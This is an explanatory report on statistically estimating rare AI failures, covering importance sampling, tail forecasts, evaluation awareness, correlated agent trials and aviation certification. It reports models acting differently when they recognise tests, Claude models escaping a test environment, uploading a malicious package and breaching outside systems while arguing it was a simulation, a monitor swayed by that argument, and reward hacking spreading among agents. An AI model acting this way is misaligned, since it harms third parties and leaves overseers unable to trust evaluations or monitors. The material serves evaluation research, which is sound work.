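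A language model may fail in only a small fraction of its replies to the same query, because software picks its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. For each request, they generated one reply by always picking the model's most likely next token, then 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

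| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, single most likely wording | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which replies were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 on average, it would produce at least one false alarm on 63% of requests, since each request had 10,000 replies. Its false-alarm rate is probably lower than that, because it flagged nothing on 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. Some of the rare failures recorded for the other models could still be the judge's errors.

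### Importance sampling by hand

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure by testing a modified system that fails more often, then correcting for the modification. Testers draw outputs from the modified system, called the proposal, and give each failure a weight:

weight = probability of this output from the real system ÷ its probability from the proposal

Outputs that don't fail count as zero. The average over all the samples is the estimate.

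Suppose that, on one particular message, the charity's agent leaks a record only if it makes three unlikely word choices in a row, each with probability 1%. The true leak rate is 0.01³, or one in a million. The engineers build a proposal that makes each of these choices with probability 50% and otherwise behaves identically. It leaks with probability 0.5³, or one in eight, and each leak has a weight of

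(0.01 ÷ 0.5)³ = 0.000008

If 1,000 samples contain 125 leaks, the estimate is 125 × 0.000008 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. The number of leaks varies by chance, so the estimate is typically off by about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 143 million replies to be as accurate.

This works only if the proposal covers every way the system can fail. Suppose the agent also leaks whenever it picks a certain odd word, which it does nine times in a million, and the proposal picks this word only once in a million. The true leak rate is now ten in a million. But 999 times out of 1,000, the engineers' sample won't contain the odd word, and they will again estimate about one in a million. The other time, the sample will contain one such leak with a weight of 9, and the estimate will jump to about 0.9%, some 900 times too high. The method is still correct on average over many repetitions, but the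 charity runs it only once. If the proposal never picks the odd word at all, the estimate stays at about one in a million no matter how many samples the engineers take.

The usual results would not reveal the mistake, because all 125 leaks have the same weight and the calculated error is small, as in an ideal run.

Engineers also use importance sampling on simulated cars. They make dangerous events more common in the simulator, then weight the crashes to correct for this. The resulting crash rate applies to the simulator's traffic, which may differ from real traffic. According to He and colleagues, simulated tests can understate the risk when the model of the vehicle or its surroundings is wrong. If pedestrians step out from behind parked cars ten times as often in a real city as in the simulator, simulating more miles will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

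### Proposals for language models

The engineers in the example knew which words to make more likely, but with a real model they have to search for a proposal, and they need access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues used activation steering. They recorded a model's internal values on safe and unsafe examples, took the difference between the two averages, and added a multiple of it to the internal values while the model generated text. To keep the steered model close to the original, they blended the two models' word probabilities or switched back to the original after the first few tokens.

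With this method, 1,000 steered replies per request gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones. Across all their tests, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They left out requests where none of the 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful, because these gave no reference figure. The comparison is therefore little evidence that the method is accurate for the much smaller probabilities it also reports.

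When asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about five in a trillion of giving a harmful reply. Another model then reworded the question in 25 ways, without trying to trick Phi-4. The wording most likely to get a harmful reply had an estimated probability of 0.15%, about 300 million times higher. Even if the first estimate is off by a factor of a thousand, an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how often Phi-4 would reply harmfully when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

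Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of even rarer events. They adjust the model's weights by gradient descent to make the rare event more likely, with a penalty that keeps the new model near the original. This works without examples of the failure, but it needs a signal that shows whether the model is getting closer to producing one. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish separately. In one group of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the compute used to train the adjusted model. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within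 a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

A factor of 16 is a good result for a failure that ordinary sampling would need billions of replies to find, but it is too imprecise to compare two models whose failure rates differ by a factor of three. Yang and colleagues watch for unstable weights during training and strengthen the penalty when they appear, which stops the proposal from concentrating on a few easily found failures. But this check uses only the replies the proposal produces, so it can miss a type of failure that the proposal never produces.

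Long outputs make the problem worse, because the weight of a reply is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the real model is 1% more likely than the proposal to pick each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is about 21,000. An agent that works for hours produces far more than 1,000 tokens. The models in these experiments were also small. The largest that Yang and colleagues used had 2.6 billion parameters.

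### Forecasts from the worst queries

Estimates for single queries don't tell a developer what will happen across the millions of different ones that users send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst queries in a small test. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model produces the harmful behaviour, and they keep the ten largest values. They then assume that the largest values follow a pattern that extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, predicts for many kinds of data. If p is the failure probability of the worst query among n, a graph of

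−log(−log p) against log n

is a straight line. They fit the line to the ten values and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

As a simplified example with two points, suppose that the worst query in 100 typically fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to about 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst query in 10,000 should therefore fail about once in 465 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A test that produced no harmful replies could still indicate that some user will soon find a prompt that works fairly often.

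The forecasts are sensitive to the test sample. If the worst query in 1,000 had failed with probability 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 would be one failure in about 370 attempts, a sixfold change in the forecast from a threefold change in the data.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote up to 100,000 requests for each substance, so they could check forecasts against a larger sample. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query probability. Across all settings, including tests with as few as 100 queries, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average.

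A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries' scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time. The new method underestimated it 34% of the time. Overestimating the risk is the better error for a safety test, but a developer who relies on a single forecast from the new method still has about a one in three chance of getting an estimate that is too low.

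Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any replies, but real users can get the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were correct in 75% of cases about whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, but a model's answers may not match what it does as an agent.

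Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, about ten of them will produce one.

The method assumes that users' queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that the ten largest values already show how the extremes behave. If users start sharing a new way around the model's refusals, the line no longer describes the queries the model receives. The experiments also extended to at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, while a popular model handles billions a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but nobody has checked, because generating that many test queries would cost too much.

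Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their importance-sampling estimates. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, estimated the risk of each rewording, and used a random 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risks among the rest. The predictions were reliable, but the random split put rewordings of nearly every request in both groups. Predicting the risk of an entirely new kind of request would be harder.

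### When the input is random

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024), who both worked at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), studied a different source of chance, the input. The model always outputs its highest-scoring token, and the input is random text from one of eight specified sources. The task is to estimate how often the model outputs a particular token. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers so that they could run each on about 4.3 billion inputs and find the true frequencies. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

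"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling over inputs with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling changes the input text step by step to make the target token more likely. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs and studies the internal values just before the final output. One version of it splits each set of values into a part that makes the target token more likely and a part that covers everything else. It then combines the first part from each input with the second part from every other input, so 65,000 runs give over 4 billion combinations. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

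Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. But Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know outside an experiment.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment, on tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token, so it estimated the probability as zero. Extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which fits the suspicion that the two parts are not independent. The "true" values are also rough for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion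 inputs.

Parulekar and Liu added a method called multilevel splitting, which turns one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It scores each set of internal values by how close the target token is to ranking first, keeps the best sets, copies them, varies the copies slightly and repeats. If a tenth of the sets pass each level, nine levels reach a probability of one in a billion. The variations have to follow a statistical model of the network's internal values, and where that model's tails were wrong, the method sometimes greatly underestimated the probability.

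The best method depended on how the scoring penalized errors. Splitting won or tied when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older extrapolation method won because it tended to overestimate. The more cautious method is probably the better choice for deciding whether to release a model, but a company that wants to know whether a repair reduced a risk needs the less biased one.

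### Estimates from the weights alone

ARC's larger aim is to do better than sampling by using the structure of the network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe occurs only if three independent conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find this directly, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. But the estimate can be badly wrong if the conditions are not independent. If all three always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate.

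For a single unit in a network, no sampling is necessary. Suppose a unit has weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and its two inputs are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Their weighted sum is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so it exceeds 3 with probability 0.135%. Estimating this probability by sampling, with a typical relative error of 10%, would take about 74,000 runs.

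After a ReLU, the values no longer form a bell curve, and units in the same layer depend on each other. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles this by tracking cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. The first are the means, the second are the variances and the covariances between pairs of units, and the third and later measure departures from a bell curve. An algorithm calculates how each layer changes them, up to a chosen order. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network like the ones verified by hand earlier. In a wide MLP with random weights, each unit's input is the sum of hundreds of small, nearly unrelated contributions, so it stays close to a bell curve and a few cumulants describe it well.

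On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error of under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs of the network. At that rate, 5,695 random inputs would almost always contain no events, and an estimate based on them would be worse on average than guessing zero. The advantage shrinks with depth, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling. The comparison also measures computation in arithmetic operations, and in running time the current software is often slower than sampling.

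The main limitation is that the weights must be random. A trained network may work because of some of the departures from a bell curve that the algorithm ignores. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC accepts that handling trained networks is essential for practical use and expects it to be much harder. ARC hopes to catch a model that behaves well on every training input but would act against its developers' wishes in some rare situation, which ordinary sampling might never reveal.

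ARC proposes giving the algorithm an explanation of the network's structure, written for a computer and built up during training. People might not be able to read it, and it could be as large as the network. Without a good explanation, the estimates could be very wrong. ARC describes a network that outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimated average close to 1. ARC's kind of estimator would count only those 100 outputs if its starting estimate were zero and it had no reason to link those inputs to the rest. If the network takes 20 yes-or-no values, there are about a million possible inputs, so the estimated average would be about 0.0001, even if the network outputs 1 every time.

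## When do probabilistic estimates mislead?

A probabilistic estimate misleads when one of the assumptions behind it is false. The confidence interval does not include this error, because it covers only chance variation in the choice of tests. Most estimates assume that the tests resemble real use, that nobody is searching for failures, that the system behaves the same way during tests, that the trials are independent, and that the testers measure the indicator correctly. Trials that are not independent are the easiest to deal with, because statisticians have a formula for them, but nobody has a reliable correction for a system that recognises tests.

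### When the inputs change

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system is tested on and those it meets in use. Suppose the charity tests its agent on 9,000 routine messages and 1,000 from relatives of donors who have died. The agent mishandles 9 of the routine messages (0.1%) and 20 of the relatives' messages (2%), so its average failure rate is 0.29%. The charity then runs a campaign about gifts in wills, and relatives begin to send 30% of its messages. The failure rate rises to 0.67%, although the agent has not changed.

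The charity can calculate the new figure without new tests by reweighting the old ones, as in importance sampling. Each test message from a relative gets a weight of 3 (30% of mail in use ÷ 10% of the tests), and each routine one gets a weight of about 0.78 (70% ÷ 90%). This works only if the failure rate for each kind of message stays the same and somebody recorded which kind each message was. If the tests included no messages from relatives, reweighting could not account for failures on those messages.

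Monitoring software that passes unfamiliar messages to staff can detect changes in the messages themselves. It cannot detect when the correct reply changes but the messages stay the same, as would happen if the charity adopted stricter privacy rules. Staff have to mark a fresh sample of replies under the new rules to detect that kind of change.

Small differences in a test's instructions can greatly change the estimate it produces. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

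OpenAI also tried to make its tests as close to real use as possible. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had GPT-6 Astra write a new ending while another model simulated the software tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of the tasks, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a 53% reduction, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% from chance variation in the two counts.

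OpenAI warns that this result applies mainly to its internal use, because outside customers use the model differently. The replay also starts from conversations that other models helped write, so it leaves out any problems Astra would have caused earlier. Waymo's crash figures had a similar gap, because they excluded the freeways where its cars later drove into closed lanes.

### When someone is looking for failures

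Suppose one of a billion possible messages makes the charity's agent leak a record. A random test of 10,000 messages has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. An attacker can do much better by learning from the replies. If each reply ruled out half of the remaining possibilities, 30 messages would be enough, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. Real replies seldom give such clear clues, but an attacker who finds the message can send it every day and share it with others. The one-in-a-billion rate is correct for random messages, but it doesn't predict how often this attacker will cause a leak.

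Testers therefore need to report how many attempts an attacker had. In OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, where an agent reads a document that contains hostile instructions, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could be higher because attackers learn, or lower if the model resists nearly all attacks of the same kind. For attempts to talk the model out of its refusals, OpenAI also used a stricter measure, which counts a success only if the model withstands all n attempts.

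Comparisons between models can also mislead. OpenAI built a fixed set of hostile prompts using attacker programs instructed to defeat its earlier models. Those models did badly, which makes the newer one look better. As a partial remedy, half of the prompts came from an attacker not used in training, and a separate test used attackers that adapted to the model's answers.

Even so, these results depend on the attacker's skill. Nobody can randomly sample future attackers, so a clean record against current attackers does not set a statistical limit on what they will achieve. For the most serious harms, a proof that covers every message, such as the one about the charity's gateway, is worth more than a lower average.

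### When the system recognises a test

Let a be the share of tests that a model treats as tests, q₁ its failure rate in those, and q₂ its failure rate in the ones it treats as real. The measured failure rate is

a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₂

If the model treats all real use as real, its failure rate in use is q₂. Suppose the measured rate is 1% and the model never fails when it recognises a test. The rate in use is then 2% if it recognises half of the tests, 10% if it recognises nine in ten, and 100% if it recognises 99 in 100.

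Recent models are already well into this range. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects future Astra models to recognise every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course. The evidence doesn't support so strong a prediction, but the estimates would become nearly useless well before models recognised every evaluation.

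A model could also recognise a test and behave no differently. One way to check is to tell the model that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one line to a prompt, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one artificial task, and the author calls it very tentative.

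Older experiments support the same conclusion. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misaligned behaviour increased in some cases when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test. The model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement. A speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that covert behaviour also increased when researchers removed a model's reasoning about being evaluated.

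Developers rarely publish how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that recognition of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader knows something about *a* but nothing about the difference between q₁ and q₂.

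The main remedy for models recognising tests is to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic reduced recognition by rewriting its test scenarios to be more plausible and adding a program that checks for realism. OpenAI's replay of real tasks should be hard to tell from ordinary work, yet GPT-6 Astra still mentioned evaluation in its reasoning on 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model mentioned evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

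### The test incidents of 2026

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case that its first search had missed.

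In all four, the model was asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described all this as a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

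Anthropic at first treated the cybersecurity incidents mostly as operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), after rerunning Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task.

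Tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built one, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

Neither the 82% figure nor a count of incidents gives the rate in ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents, or one per 120 million. That count is uninformative because hardly any of those runs combined an impossible task with an accidental internet connection. The 82% comes from runs that did combine such conditions, but in those runs an automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, and some models correctly called the exercise a simulation. Anthropic also doesn't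 know how often the conditions arise in ordinary use, which it would need to know to estimate the rate. It calls designing tests that represent real use an open research problem.

### When trials are related

Test questions often come in groups, such as ten questions about the same document. If a model misunderstands the document, it may get all ten wrong. Let m be the number of questions in each group and ρ the correlation between two results in the same group, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The average of a group then has a variance of

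(σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where σ² is the variance of a single result. For independent questions it would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is called the design effect, and dividing the number of questions by it gives the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. For 1,000 questions in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and 1,000 ÷ 5.5 is about 182.

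If the model answers 80% of the questions correctly, a calculation that treats the questions as independent gives a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points either way, but the correct margin is 5.8 points. Adding questions to the same groups would hardly reduce it, because 100 groups with this correlation can never give more precision than 200 independent questions. Writing new groups of questions would reduce it more.

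| How 1,000 questions are grouped, with ρ = 0.5 | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 separate questions | 1,000 |
| 500 groups of 2 | 667 |
| 100 groups of 10 | 182 |
| 10 groups of 100 | 20 |

Testers can usually estimate the correlation ρ from their results, but not if no test fails. Suppose the charity's staff wrote 1,000 messages, had software reword each one ten ways to make up the 10,000, and found no leaks. The cautious choice is then to count each original message as one test, which raises the upper limit on the leak rate from 0.03% to 0.3%.

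*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Most people who quote a benchmark score want to know the accuracy on the wider population. Running the same 1,000 questions repeatedly can establish accuracy on those questions very precisely, but an estimate for the wider population needs a larger margin of error because it also depends on which questions the designers chose.

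### Cheating that spreads

AI agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent's failure can cause another's. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions told them to report any task they could not complete and not to write code specifically to pass a test. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

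When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated too. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Over several rounds, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Agents near each other could have cheated for some shared reason, so the comparison between neighbours does not prove on its own that the cheating spread. The experiments with planted records are better evidence. With one model, GPT-4.1, adding one accepted cheat to an otherwise honest record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Catching the cheats only partly protected against this. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated.

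The effect is not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems of one type. But for a susceptible model, a failure rate measured on single agents can be wrong by a factor of more than ten when applied to a team.

Large teams also provide less evidence than their size suggests. If the correlation between any two agents in a team of 256 is only 0.1, the design effect is 26.5, so the team provides about as much evidence as ten independent agents. Vaid found more cheating in networks with random links than in ones where neighbours also knew each other (34% against 26%). There were only 12 networks, and Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect this difference, though it would look conclusive if the thousands of agents were treated as independent. Developers who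 plan to release agents in teams should test whole teams and count each team as one trial.

### When the measurement is wrong

Suppose that an agent misbehaves in 0.1% of tests. A grader, which may be a person or another model, catches 80% of these cases but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It reports a rate of

0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.005 = 0.0058

or 0.58%, nearly six times the true figure. If the testers knew both error rates exactly, they could work backwards to 0.1%. But if they knew only that the false-alarm rate was between 0.4% and 0.6%, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.23%. For rare failures, then, it is usually better to have people check every flagged case than to rely on a correction.

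They should also check some of the cases that the grader passed. In Vaid's first experiment, only 78% of the submissions that a detection program flagged were cheats. Other language models then read all the flagged submissions in every experiment and a random tenth of the rest, without knowing which condition each submission came from. After Vaid revised the detector, at least 99% of its flags were correct in the next six experiments.

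A grader's errors can also depend on the model it is grading. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. An error rate measured on one model's transcripts may therefore be badly wrong for another's.

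Another source of error is contamination, which occurs when benchmark questions, or close copies, appear in a model's training data. If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions and gets 60% of the others right, it scores 72%. The usual remedy is to write new questions. OpenAI was concerned that GPT-6 Astra's training data might have included old software flaws, so it built an extra test from flaws of the previous three months. Such a test goes out of date once its questions are public. Even an uncontaminated score may not predict performance on real work, as Epoch AI found when it gave models its own tasks.

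Mistakes in running or reporting tests can also mislead. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed several benchmark figures after publishing them. Some of the changes raised Astra's scores or lowered those of Anthropic's models. The changes may all have been corrections, but readers can judge that only if a company lists what it changed and why. OpenAI's system card includes such a list, and one of the entries is a health benchmark the company had set up wrongly.

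Choosing what to report after seeing the results causes a bias that uncertainty intervals don't show. If a new model is no better than the old one, and each of 20 independent indicators has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A company that publishes only that indicator will mislead people, even though the number is correct. Vaid guarded against this by writing down the design, main outcome and predictions of each experiment before running it.

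### A flawed estimate or none

A figure such as 0.03% looks exact, and people tend to remember it and forget the assumptions behind it. Estimates can go wrong in so many ways that people may be tempted to abandon them and rely on experienced people's judgement.

But someone who says that the agent "seems safe" is making the same assumptions without listing them. Unlike a general impression that testing went well, a stated estimate lets the charity's staff change one assumption and see how the result changes. The upper limit is 0.6 leaks a day if all 10,000 messages count as independent tests, but six if only the 1,000 originals count. The staff can see that rewording the messages added little and that they need to write more originals.

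A difference in test scores can be real even when it falls within the usual variation between runs. According to Anthropic's account of training Mythos 5, the company made two versions of the model, one with some extra training on respecting limits and one without. The version without it did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the training a mistake. The estimate was too imprecise to settle the matter, but it pointed in the right direction, and a larger test might have shown that the difference was real.

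An estimate is still worse than none when its assumptions plainly do not hold. The charity has no defensible figure for how often a determined attacker would succeed. If it gives its trustees the 0.03% without saying that the figure excludes attackers, they may reasonably think it includes them.

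## What evidence do regulators, standards and safety cases ask for?

Regulators and standards bodies mostly ask for test results that meet targets set beforehand, along with records of how the developer built the system. They accept proof for conventional software and for some narrow questions about small neural networks. Hardly any set a numerical limit on the risk from general-purpose AI models. Developers can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

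### Aircraft software

Aviation authorities sort software into levels according to the worst effect a failure could have, and each effect has a usual limit on how often it may happen. The last column applies the rule of three to that limit.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
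| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

The software's level determines how much evidence the developer must produce in place of running it for 3 billion hours. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D, most of them about requirements, reviews and tests. Since 2011, a supplement called DO-333 has let developers replace some of the tests with proofs.

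These methods work badly for neural networks. Testers of conventional software check that their tests have run every part of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that every neuron takes part in every calculation, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a network. They report that EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, will not accept machine learning at levels A and B at first, because there is too little experience with it and no accepted way to assure it. Testing also becomes impractical between levels C and B. A hundred copies of a system running day and night would complete the 300,000 hours for level C in about four months, but the 30 million hours for level B would take 34 years.

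### Where EASA wants proof and where it wants statistics

EASA set out its expectations in a March 2024 concept paper. Applicants must test the network on data kept apart from the training data, check it against each requirement and try inputs designed to fool it. Their tests must also cover every pair of values for any two operating conditions. Ten conditions, such as cloud and speed, with five values each give almost 10 million full combinations but only 1,125 pairs. One test flight covers 45 pairs, so covering them all is practical, but this can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine.

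The concept paper describes formal methods as promising for showing robustness, but so far limited to local evaluations, meaning proofs about small neighbourhoods of inputs. EASA expects more from them later, when engineers convert the trained network to run on aircraft hardware and must show that the conversion has not harmed its properties. EASA expects this to require specific methods and gives formal methods as an example. Proof suits this task because the trained network serves as the specification, so engineers don't have to define in pixels what a runway looks like.

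EASA's main statistical demand is for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a network will do on new inputs than on its training data. One formula in the concept paper is

gap < √{[d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n}

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of examples that networks of this design could fit however they were labelled. Suppose d is 100,000, which even a fairly small network can reach, and δ is 5%. With a million training examples, the bound allows the error rate on new inputs to be up to 55 percentage points higher than in training, which is too loose to be useful. Tightening the bound to one point would take about 12 billion examples.

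EASA acknowledges that such generalisation bounds are often too loose for large models, and suggests using a separate test set instead. A standard inequality shows that 15,000 independent test examples are enough to establish, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one, whatever the size of the network. In practice, meeting the demand for a generalisation bound therefore means ordinary testing, which assumes that the test data resemble real use.

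EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried formal methods in a joint project that reported in April 2023. Their network estimated the remaining working life of aircraft bearings for maintenance crews on the ground. One property to verify was stability, meaning that a small change in the sensor readings should not greatly change the estimate. Another was monotonicity, which here means that signs of greater wear should never lengthen a bearing's predicted life. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) explains that the researchers reduced these global properties to a representative set of cases that existing verifiers could handle. Each case has a proof, but whether the cases represent all the others is a statistical question. The project also used statistical methods, for example to check data quality, and concluded that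 formal tools still needed to scale to larger networks.

### A table of the network's mistakes

For some small systems, engineers can check every input instead of choosing between proof and statistics. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems related to ACAS Xu. They trained a network to imitate a large table of advice, ran it on every entry and stored its mistakes in a smaller table. In flight, the software would look in the smaller table first and use the network only if it found nothing there.

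Together, the networks and the table of their mistakes give the same advice as the original table at every point in it. In the best designs, the networks got at least 97% of the entries right. For the system that advises turns, the networks and the table of mistakes took up nearly a thousand times less space than the original table. Even a poor network would be acceptable, because it would only make the table of mistakes longer.

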